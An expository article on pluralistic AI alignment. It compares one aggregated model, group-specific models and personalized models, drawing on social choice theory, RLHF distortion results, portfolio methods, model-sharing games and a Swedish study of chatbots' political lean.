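# One Aligned AI or Many: A Single Aggregated Model, Several Models, or Personalized Ones

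## The question, and what happens when one model serves everyone

Developers of AI assistants teach them how to behave partly by asking people which answers they prefer. People disagree about politics, religion and how blunt medical advice should be, among other things, so a developer has to decide whose preferences a system should follow. The developer can build a single aggregated model, which learns from the combined feedback of many people and behaves by the same standards for everyone. A developer can also build several models for different groups, or personalize a model so that its answers adapt to each user. Designs in between include a model that lays out several views in one answer and a small portfolio of models chosen so that every user finds one close to the best possible for them. Researchers call the wider project of designing AI around a range of values pluralistic alignment.

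In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper from a machine-learning conference, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) compared the choice to a group voting on a restaurant. If the group disagrees strongly, it can split up so that everyone eats where they want and the minority isn't dragged somewhere it dislikes. They tentatively suggested that people who disagree about AI might likewise split between AI systems, but listed several drawbacks, including the risk of conflict between systems with different goals.

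Developers can define the groups *ex ante*, before anyone gives feedback, as when each country builds a system from its own citizens' feedback. Or they can define them *ex post*, by collecting everyone's feedback and then grouping people who gave similar answers. Countries are easy to identify and already have institutions, but a national system still has to deal with disagreement among its citizens. Groups formed from feedback reflect how people disagree, but their membership depends on which questions the developer asked.

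Whether it is worth using more than one model depends on how badly a single model serves people who disagree. Some of the harm is unavoidable with any single model, but some comes from the way developers combine the feedback, and a better method could remove that part without adding models.

### Why fitting one reward model is already a vote

The usual method of combining feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the standard approach for frontier models. First, people see a prompt with two candidate answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. Finally, reinforcement learning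 adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. The result is a policy, which is a rule that turns a prompt into a distribution over answers.

The disagreement disappears in the second step. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

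This is a sensible way to study one person who sometimes makes mistakes. But if 60% of people always choose A over B and 40% always choose B, the data look exactly the same as if one person had picked A six times in ten. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that the method treats each choice as a noisy reading of a truth common to everyone, when people can legitimately differ because they hold different values. When they do differ, the fitted score is a compromise between them, and the fitting procedure is a voting rule, even if no one intended it to be.

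Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. One of its basic lessons is that the outcome can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. No rule is perfect, either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and deciding between any two options solely by how people rank those two.

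In the simplest setting, RLHF combines people's preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Dividing an option's points by the highest possible total gives its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen rival.

That second description explains the link with reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this link. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, they reproduce each answer's overall win rate, because if they predicted too low a win rate for some answer, raising its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so ranking answers by score gives the same order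 as ranking them by win rate.

The proof assumes idealized conditions in which the developer knows how the population divides on every pair of answers and can give each answer its own score. Real reward models score every answer with the same set of parameters, which can make the results worse. Micha notes that when the score is a linear function of an answer's features, the Bradley–Terry method can fail to rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the first.

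### Two different losses

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A question has three possible answers, A, B and C. For 60% of users, A is worth 1, C 0.7 and B 0.2. For the other 40%, B is worth 1, C 0.7 and A 0.2. Every user ranks the answers correctly by these values.

| What users receive | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Borda points per voter | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
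| A for everyone | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.68 |
| C for everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| B for everyone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| A for the 60%, B for the 40% | 1 | 1 | – | 1.00 |

Borda count has a reputation for favouring compromises, but here it picks A over the compromise, C, which would be slightly better on average and much better for the minority. Two models, one for each group, would give everybody their favourite.

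The gap between 0.68 and 0.70 is the cost of a poor choice among single answers, and a better voting rule can recover it. The gap between 0.70 and 1.00 is the cost of giving everyone the same answer. No voting rule can touch that one. Randomizing does not help either, since the average utility of a mixture lies between the averages of the answers in it. Only different answers for different people can close this gap, whether they come from separate models or from one model that knows whom it is talking to. (The relative size of the two gaps is an accident of the invented numbers.)

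Counting the same ballots differently would not recover even the small loss. A beats both B and C in majority votes, so rules based on head-to-head majorities also pick A. A developer could not learn from the rankings that C is the better choice. If C were worth only 0.5 to the larger group, everyone's ranking would stay the same, but C's average would drop to 0.58 and A would be the better choice. A better rule needs some evidence of how strong people's preferences are. Ratings would supply it, and Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding options, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long people take to decide.

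Another weakness of Borda count is that adding a near-copy of one option can change the winner. This matters for chatbots, which can phrase one answer in a hundred ways. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of C that everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, the points run from 3 to 0. A now gets 1.8 points per voter and C gets 2.0, so C wins, even though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. The outcome happens to improve here, but only because of which paraphrases were on the list.

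Ordinary RLHF data contain some information about how strongly people feel, because people who barely care choose less consistently, but the fitting step uses this information poorly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who drew attention to the Borda connection in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), found that preference learning tends to give too little weight to very high and very low utilities. In their example, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about being told of Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and the learned model undervalues that information.

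Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give a starker example in *The Sign Estimator*. Seventy percent of people mildly prefer an option, valuing it at 1 against 0 for the alternative, and 30% find it terrible. The first group chooses the option 73% of the time, which alone gives the option 51% of all choices. RLHF therefore favours it no matter how terrible the other 30% find it. Under some assumptions about the data, the paper shows that RLHF weights each person by how unpredictable their choices are, so people with the strongest preferences count least.

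### How bad can it get?

Examples like these show that a loss is possible, but not how large it can become. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) introduces a way to measure this. It gives every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, then divides the average utility of the best possible single policy by that of the policy a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best single policy, while one with a distortion of 2 can, in the worst case, give people on average half the utility that the best single policy would have given them.

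The results depend on β, which describes how reliably a comparison reveals a preference. A person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's utility. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the one they value more 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5.

Reliable comparisons are worse for this purpose because slips carry information about how strongly people feel. When β is low, a person with a slight preference slips more often than a person with a strong one, and the difference shows up in the totals. When β is high, hardly anyone slips, so a slight preference looks like a strong one. This happens in the 60/40 example. If its users compare answers with β = 1, C narrowly beats A, with 50.4% of the choices, and is also the Borda winner. At β = 5, A beats C with 52.1% and is the Borda winner.

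Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable if each user gives one comparison. No method can guarantee better than

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

once there are enough possible answers. For large β this is close to β/2, which they write as (1/2 + o(1))β, the o(1) standing for a correction that vanishes as β grows. The exact value is about 1.08 at β = 1 and about 2.5 at β = 5.

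The proof uses an example with β = 5 and a long list of answers, one of which is better than the rest. About a fifth of the users value the better answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. On average, the better answer is worth about 0.20 and each of the others about 0.08. But the proportions are chosen so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. Even infinitely many comparisons would therefore not show which answer is better, and a method can only guess.

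Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, does as well as this limit allows. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy scores when people prefer its answer to its opponent's. It looks for a policy that no opponent can beat on average. The best single policy is one of those opponents, so people prefer the trained policy's answers to the best single policy's at least half the time. Because the logistic curve stays between two straight lines, a win rate of at least one half guarantees a minimum average utility for the trained policy, and this minimum matches the unavoidable bound exactly. Nash learning would still pick A in the 60/40 example at β = 5, where the loss is about 3%. The bound of 2.5 applies to the worst possible population, and the loss should be much smaller for most populations.

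RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far training may move the policy, its distortion grows at least in proportion to β, with a lower bound about twice the optimum for large β, and at most in proportion to β². In practice, developers limit how far the policy may move from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Gölz and colleagues show that under this limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

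Their construction for the exponential result has three answers and shows how RLHF goes wrong. Nearly everyone loves answer c, slightly likes a and sees no value in b. A tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how each does against c. Both do badly, but the minority's votes put b slightly ahead of a. This would not matter if the policy could give answer c, but the reference model almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps the policy from learning to. That leaves a and b, and the training favors b because its score is higher. At β = 5, a minority of 3% is enough to cause this, even though a is then more than six times as good as b on average.

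That situation is peculiar because people spend their time judging an answer that the model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, studies a version of RLHF that caps the scores. It suggests that the exponential growth comes mostly from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model produces. In a typical case, distortion grows roughly as β times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the optimum. The exponential result therefore seems to be mainly a reason to collect comparisons on the kind of answers the model actually gives, and much weaker evidence against using RLHF for diverse users in general.

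### What distortion leaves out

Distortion is defined by comparison with the best *single* policy. High distortion therefore means that a developer trained one model badly and could have trained a better one that also served everyone. So although these results show that RLHF can fail a diverse population badly, they do not show that each group needs its own model.

The remedies fit that reading, since they keep one model. Nash learning changes the training objective. Aouad and colleagues change only how they fit the reward model, training it to predict which answer wins each comparison, regardless of the margin. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real users, the share of pairs on which the reward model contradicted the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. Their proof that the method works assumes that people's utilities are spread evenly on both sides of the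 average. The 60/40 population breaks that assumption, and if people chose without error, the method would pick A there too.

Conversely, a method can have a distortion of 1, the best possible score, and still leave a great deal of dissatisfaction. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally large groups and two answers, where each group values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy that serves both groups gives an average utility of 1/2, however it mixes the answers, so every method has a distortion of 1. Giving each group its preferred answer doubles the average to 1. The case for more than one model has to rest on gaps like this one, which distortion in the original sense does not measure.

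Brodkey and colleagues also looked for such a gap in real tastes. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one error-free comparison per person, and used Nash learning to find one lottery over the coffees for everyone. They then compared it with the best fixed lottery for each of six overlapping groups: everyone together, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The worst-served group's own best lottery was on average 1.28 times as good as the one it received. When the policy could take group membership into account, the figure fell to 1.08.

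Serving the four coffees at random, with no training, gave 1.12. Learning one policy for everyone raised the average across the population but lowered it for several groups. The sizes of these gaps may not carry over, because four coffees are very different from a chatbot's answers and the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. Still, the single policy came from the method with the best guarantee for the average user.

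## From one flexible model to many: fitting models to groups and individuals

In the coffee data, a single policy that could take group membership into account eliminated most of the worst-served group's loss, without the need for six separate policies. Developers who want to close such gaps therefore have more options than one model for everyone or one for each group. The designs below are ordered roughly from the fewest models to the most.

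### One model that can express several views

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a single model can be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. (Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of positions the public finds acceptable at a given time.) The chatbot would explain that some people support assisted dying out of respect for patients' choices, some support it only with strict safeguards, and some oppose it because they think taking a life is wrong.

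A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone specifies. It takes a prompt and an attribute, such as a school of thought or a culture, and its answer has to follow from that attribute. For example, a chatbot asked about assisted dying argues against it if the user requests a Catholic theologian's view and in favour if the user requests a libertarian's.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 65% of people in a country support assisted dying, a model matched to that country answers in favor of it about 65% of the time.

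That last property is useful for simulating a survey, and Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training weakens it. But it serves people who disagree poorly. In the 60/40 example, a model that gave A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would often give people the answer the other group prefers. Average utility would be 0.62, lower than if everyone got A. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

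An Overton answer suits people who want advice on a contested question. It needs room for several views, so it is less useful when the user wants a short answer or wants the model to do one thing rather than describe several. Deciding which views to include is difficult. Expert panels are hard to scale, and a poor selection gives fringe views the same standing as well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this.

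Only the steerable model is designed to give different people different answers, so only steering can close the gap that remains when everyone gets the best single answer. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Steering by broad labels can also lead to stereotyping. Many Catholics disagree with their church about assisted dying, and a model that relied on the label "Catholic" would misrepresent their views.

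Developers can train for Overton pluralism directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) started with a dataset of about 218,000 perspectives on social situations, removed near-duplicates, and made sure that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. In training, the model writes its own list of perspectives, then a summary for the reader. A smaller network measures how similar each item is to the reference perspectives and matches them one to one, so that a single vague sentence cannot count as covering several views. The main reward is the share of reference perspectives that the answer covers. The model gets a further reward for avoiding repetition and a small one for correct formatting.

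This worked well on small models. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 out of 100 on an automatic test of coverage when explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without being asked, beating a 20-billion-parameter model by 37.4% in relative terms. However, a language model wrote the reference perspectives and people only reviewed them afterwards, so the score partly measures agreement with the views that another model listed as reasonable. The coverage reward also counts every perspective equally, so it does nothing to prevent false balance.

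### One model for each cluster of people

If one answer cannot satisfy everyone, a developer can sort people by their feedback and train a model for each group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this. It needs comparisons labelled with who made them and a number of clusters, K.

1. Fit K reward models, and assign each person to the one that best explains their comparisons.
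2. Train K policies, one on each reward model.

The fitting and the assignment depend on each other, so the algorithm solves them together. It chooses the reward models to maximize

Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(choice j of person i),

where Pₖ is the probability that reward model k gives to a recorded choice. The inner sum measures how well one reward model explains one person, the maximum picks the best model for that person, and the outer sum adds up everybody's fit. In practice, a developer can alternate between reassigning people and refitting the models. The resulting groups are *ex post*, and nobody has to state a religion or a nationality.

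The assignment is more reliable when the clusters differ sharply. Suppose a person makes ten comparisons. If one reward model gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and another gives each 0.4, the ten choices are 1,024 times as likely under the first model, so the assignment is clear. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, they are only 2.6 times as likely, but the algorithm assigns the person to the first cluster just as firmly.

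More clusters also mean less data for each. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss. As K grows, one part of the bound increases because each reward model learns from fewer people, and another part decreases because the people in each cluster are more alike. The best K therefore depends on both how much data there is and how many kinds of people there are.

The tests so far are small. Park and colleagues took the five people who had contributed the most comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and divided them into two clusters. Clustering predicted their choices better than a single reward model did, and the gain was statistically significant on the larger of the two language models. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version with 21 people from the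 same dataset and a smaller language model. Their single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the models for their two clusters did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this is very weak evidence for clustering. It isn't strong evidence against clustering either, because the single model had barely learned to predict preferences and people probably disagree less about summaries than about politics.

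Clustering also leaves the voting problem in place on a smaller scale. Each cluster still gets a single aggregated model, so anyone whose views differ from the rest of the cluster can lose out.

### A small portfolio for every weighting of the same rewards

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by the weights they give to d fixed reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, rather than sorting people into groups. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A policy's value to a user is the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

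There are infinitely many possible weightings, but a policy trained for one is often nearly as good for similar weightings. Kim and colleagues' method, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), uses this to look for a small portfolio that contains a near-optimal policy for every weighting. It works in three steps.

PALM replaces the infinitely many weightings with a finite grid. It spaces the weights by a constant ratio, so the steps get finer as the weights get smaller, down to a cut-off. A parameter μ controls the ratio and α sets the cut-off. Even spacing would be too coarse for small weights. With steps of 0.1, a user with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 might end up at 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the second weight.

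To decide where to train a new policy, PALM compares the best policy it already has for each weighting on the grid with an upper limit on what a new one could achieve. It can calculate this limit without training another policy because the best achievable value is a convex function of the weights. Halfway between two weightings, for example, it cannot exceed the average of the best values at those two weightings. If an existing policy comes close enough to the limit, PALM does not train a new one for that weighting. Otherwise, it trains a new policy where the possible shortfall is largest.

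**Prune.** PALM then drops any policy whose weightings the others already cover.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains at most

d(2 + (6/μ)log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. With two rewards, μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that is about 96. With three rewards it is about 6,900. Even the limit of 96 policies for two rewards comes with a very loose guarantee, under which a user could lose 60% of the best achievable value and then a further amount equal to 60% of the largest total reward that any policy can earn. Setting μ to 0.05 and α to 0.01 cuts the two figures to 10% and 6%, but raises the limit for two rewards to about 1,100 policies. (These figures leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model.)

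The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller, and the table gives the largest one for each task. The worst loss is the biggest shortfall on any test weighting, compared with a policy made specially for that weighting.

| Task | Rewards | Weightings on the grid | Policies tried | Policies kept | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% |
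| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% |

On HelpSteer, 11 or 12 training runs replaced a grid that would have needed 14,911. The first few extra policies usually bring most of the benefit. On Safety Alignment, the worst loss was 44% with one policy, 5.4% with two and 1.6% with three. On the mathematics problems, where the rewards were brevity and helpfulness, a single policy lost at most 7.8%. The number of models a developer needs seems to depend a lot on how strongly the rewards conflict.

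The experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and automatic scores in place of users' opinions. The researchers built the HelpSteer portfolios using four of its 19 rewards, but the same portfolios did only moderately worse when tested on all 19.

A bigger limitation is that PALM describes users only by the weights they give to a shared set of reward functions. These weights cannot be negative, so someone who dislikes jokes can give humour a weight of zero but cannot ask for less of it. People may also disagree about what is harmless, and PALM cannot represent that disagreement because one reward function scores harmlessness for everyone. If the developer trained that function on pooled feedback, it already favours the majority's idea of harm.

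An example from Safety Alignment shows how little reward weights reveal about a model's opinions. Kim and colleagues asked several policies, "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" A policy with all the weight on one reward answered that it depends on your perspective, and a second policy, with all the weight on the other reward, answered that it is not wrong. A 70/30 mixture replied that people generally consider it wrong, while a 50/50 mixture gave almost the same answer as the second policy. A user who chose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could not have told from the weights which answer the model would give. Kim and colleagues suggest letting people compare example responses from a short menu, which seems more sensible than asking them for weights.

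### Adapting one model to each user

A language model writes by repeatedly computing

p(next word | text so far),

the probability of each possible next word given everything before it. A personalized model computes

p(next word | text so far, user)

instead. The "user" can be a written profile, a memory of past conversations or a list of numbers learned from that person's choices. The model's weights stay the same, but the same prompt can lead to different answers.

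A developer can put a profile into the prompt without any further training. Training a model to suit each user takes more, because reinforcement learning needs a score for how much *this* person would like an answer, and few people will make the thousands of comparisons that a reward model of their own would require. The usual solution is to assume that people differ in only a few ways. The score that user u gives to answer y to prompt x is then

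r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y).

φ turns an answer into a short list of features, which the developer learns from everyone's comparisons, and λ_u is a list of the same length that describes the user. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by the user's number for it. If the features were bluntness and detail, a user with the numbers 2 and −1 would like blunt, brief answers, though learned features rarely have such clear meanings. As in PALM, each user is represented by weights on shared components, but here the components come from the data and the weights can be negative.

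Sharing features across users saves a great deal of data. If a language model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, separate linear reward models for a thousand users have about 4.1 million parameters in total. If the users instead share ten features, each a weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers, the total is about 51,000. For a new user, the developer can keep the features and fit only ten weights.

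Personalization still needs feedback from each user. Park and colleagues analyse both this design and clustering. They prove that in the worst case the loss shrinks no faster than √(k/n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons the user has made. Halving the loss can therefore take four times as many comparisons from that user, however much data other people provide.

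Other people's data do help with learning the features, if those people differ in enough ways. Suppose answers vary in bluntness and in religious content, but none of the original users cares about religious content. The model then can't learn to recognize religious content from their choices, so it lacks a feature that a devout newcomer needs. Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that users' preferences spread across all the features. Disagreement among users, which ordinary RLHF treats as noise, makes the features learnable here.

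*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) looks for the weakest condition under which a system's total loss from recommending wrong answers can stay below a fixed ceiling, however long it runs. Users' preferences need to cover only the differences in features that could change which answer is best for someone. When they do, Kang proves that a simple method keeps the loss below such a ceiling by repeatedly refitting the reward model to all the choices so far and favouring the answers it scores highly. When they do not, every method in a broad class has a total loss that grows at least logarithmically with time in some population.

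The negative half of this result may matter little in practice. The condition fails only if two candidate reward models give all users nearly the same scores yet recommend different answers. But Kang also assumes that everyone's best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, so models whose scores are close enough recommend the same answers. It is hard to see how the condition could fail under these assumptions. The positive half, that varied users are enough, is safer to rely on.

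Kang's experiments simulate users who follow the assumed formula exactly. With ten users and ten features, the total loss levelled off early in a run of 400,000 rounds, as the theory predicts. Evidence from real preference data is mixed. Kang cites studies in which personalized methods did better than ordinary ones, but also 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalization often did as well or better, both at predicting choices and in the quality of their answers. A short list of numbers may not describe real people's preferences well, or people may not provide enough comparisons to estimate those numbers accurately.

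### Counting models and counting standards

One set of weights can behave as many models. A steerable model can follow a different standard of behaviour for each perspective it adopts, and a per-user model can follow a different one for each user. Conversely, a company that trains small, medium and large models on the same feedback may have three models that follow the same standard.

Some of PALM's portfolios make it even harder to say how many models there are. The four Safety Alignment policies combine the predictions of the same two models in different ways during text generation. Each HelpSteer policy adds a small set of weights to a shared base model. Only the mathematics portfolio consists of fully separate models.

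Closing the gap in the 60/40 example requires two standards, which can come from one model or several. The number of separately trained models matters more for how much training and storage are needed.

A portfolio is also easier to test, because a developer can examine five policies one at a time. Kim and colleagues give the cost of human review and of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as a reason to keep the number of policies small. If a single model instead responds to ten numbers about each user, its developer can test it only on a sample of possible users.

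Separate weights also let groups control their own models. A group that holds its own model can keep it unchanged when other models change, while users of one adaptive model can adjust only what its operator allows. This difference affects whether a group has reason to stay in a shared system.

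## When groups share a system, and who decides which ones are deployed

Conitzer and colleagues describe a group that believes an existing AI system serves it badly. The group might pool its resources and build a system that it controls, but it would lose the benefit of everyone else's data and have to pay for the training alone.

Cooperative game theory studies choices like this one. A coalition here is a group of participants who train a model together. A division of all participants into coalitions is core-stable if no set of them would all prefer to leave and form their own coalition. This is stricter than requiring that no single participant wants to leave, because someone who could never build a model alone may still want to leave if enough like-minded people come too.

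### What members gain and lose by sharing

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) works out when sharing a model benefits the participants, in a setting simple enough to give exact answers. In its example, several hospitals each want to know how well a procedure works on their own patients. They don't want to exchange patient records, so each fits a model to its own data and they average the results, an arrangement known as federated learning. Averaging reduces random noise because the estimate draws on more data. But the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so averaging also pulls each hospital's estimate away from the correct value for its own patients.

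If M members have n samples each, the expected squared error of the shared model for each member is

μ_e/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M,

where μ_e is the average noise in one sample and σ² is the variance between the members' true values. The first term shrinks as the members add data. The second measures the pull of the other members. It is zero for a member working alone and approaches σ² as the group grows.

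The table gives the errors for three members when μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Samples per member | Alone | One shared model | Everyone's data, each member's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

When members have only 5 samples each, they have too little data to estimate their own values well, and sharing a model cuts their error by a third. With 25 samples each, they can already estimate their own values fairly well, and sharing doubles their error. Sharing stops helping at n = μ_e/σ² = 10 samples each, where the noise in a member's own estimate equals the variance between members, regardless of how many members there are. Below that point, the only core-stable division puts everyone in one group, and above it everyone works alone.

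Members with different amounts of data may do better in separate groups. Suppose two members have 5 samples each and a third has 25. If all three share a model, the small members each have an error of 1.55 and the large one has 0.41. The shared model weights members by how much data they bring, so the large member makes up 71% of the average and the model mostly fits that member. The small members would do better as a pair, with an error of 1.5, even though they would lose access to most of the data. The large member would also do slightly better alone, with an error of 0.40. The only stable division is therefore to pair the small members and leave the large one alone.

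So far, each coalition has produced one model that every member has to use. In the last column of the table, each member instead averages everyone's estimates with weights of its own choosing. With 25 samples each, the best weights are about 81% on a member's own estimate and just under 10% on each of the others. The error falls to 0.32, which is lower than with either working alone or using the single shared model.

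Donahue and Kleinberg prove that with this much freedom, staying together is always core-stable, however much data each member has. Anyone who would prefer a smaller group can stay in the large one and give the unwanted members a weight of zero, so no one gains by leaving.

With a cruder kind of customization, some members may still do better by leaving together. Suppose each member can only choose how far to mix its own estimate with one common average, and that three members have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. A small member has an error of 0.333 alone and 0.280 in the full group, so it would not leave by itself. But the three small members could lower their error to 0.278 by leaving together. If each member can instead weight every other member separately, a small member's error in the full group is 0.269, so the three no longer gain by leaving.

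This suggests that personalizing AI models on a shared base could keep groups in a system they would leave if it had one standard for everyone. Models that learn common features from all users and separate weights for each user have roughly this structure. The parallel is imperfect because the proof depends on every member being able to ignore the others completely. In a commercial assistant, the operator, not the user, decides how much other people's feedback counts in the model each user receives.

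The mathematics also concerns estimation error, so applying it to conflicts of values is an analogy. Two of its assumptions fit such conflicts badly. The first is that members do not know how far they are from the average. A religious minority usually knows this well, and may have more reason to leave than you would expect from the average errors. The second is that members care only about the model they use themselves. People who disagree about what a chatbot should tell teenagers about contraception also care about the chatbot the other side uses, so giving each side its own would not end the argument.

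Building a model also costs money, and a group can break up over who pays. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) includes costs and payments and examines whether any single member would gain by switching groups. When members split each coalition's surplus equally, three of five image-recognition tests had no stable grouping, meaning that someone always wanted to move. Basing payments on how much each pair of members helped each other produced a stable grouping in all five. Five small tests are limited evidence, but they suggest that a shared system needs an acceptable way to divide the gains as well as a good model.

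### A single model that no coalition would reject

Groups might also accept one common model if it treated them all well enough. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, apply the idea of core-stability to the model itself. A coalition S, with |S| of the n members, can object to a model θ if there is another model θ′ for which

(|S|/n) · u_i(θ′) ≥ u_i(θ)

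for every member i of the coalition, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here u_i is member i's utility. Multiplying by |S|/n means that small coalitions need stronger grounds. A coalition of 40% can object only if the alternative would make its members about 2.5 times as well off.

In the 60/40 example, the test selects the compromise, C, which neither Borda count nor majority voting selected. If everyone gets A, the smaller group has a utility of 0.2. The group would get 1 from B, which counts as 0.4 after adjusting for its size. That is still more than 0.2, so it has a valid objection. If everyone gets C, both groups have 0.7. The larger group's favourite counts as only 0.6 and the smaller group's as 0.4, so neither can object.

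However, each group would still prefer its own model, which would give it 1 instead of 0.7, so passing this test doesn't mean that nobody has a reason to leave. The protection for individuals is even weaker. Each member is guaranteed at least 1/n of the best utility they could get from any model, which is very little in a system with a million users.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that such a model exists under two conditions. First, utilities must change continuously with the model's parameters. Second, for any positive weights on the members' utilities, the models that maximize the weighted sum must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two such models also maximizes the sum. Linear and logistic regression satisfy these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. For neural networks, the paper gives only an approximate guarantee among models close to the one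 training finds.

The test is also difficult to use for chatbots because it compares ratios of utilities, so the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every value in the 60/40 example changes nobody's preferences, but it lets A pass as well. From comparisons between answers, the developer can learn at most the differences between utilities, and would have to decide what counts as zero.

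### Who chooses the systems

In these models, groups are free to form and build what they like. In practice, few groups can afford to train a competitive AI system, so developers mostly decide how many systems exist and how they differ. Customers can choose between developers, so one might expect competition to provide AI systems with different values if people want them.

Evidence from Sweden suggests that it largely has not. Before the country's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models from six companies (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral) in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 political proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each prompt came in three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling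 it a bad idea, which produced about 148,000 texts. Another language model judged how far each text supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers converted these judgments into scores from −2 to +2.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reported in October that the models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out significantly. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the 107 proposals. GPT differed mainly in writing more balanced texts. Grok leaned further right on migration, crime and gender. For example, Grok scored +1.2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero.

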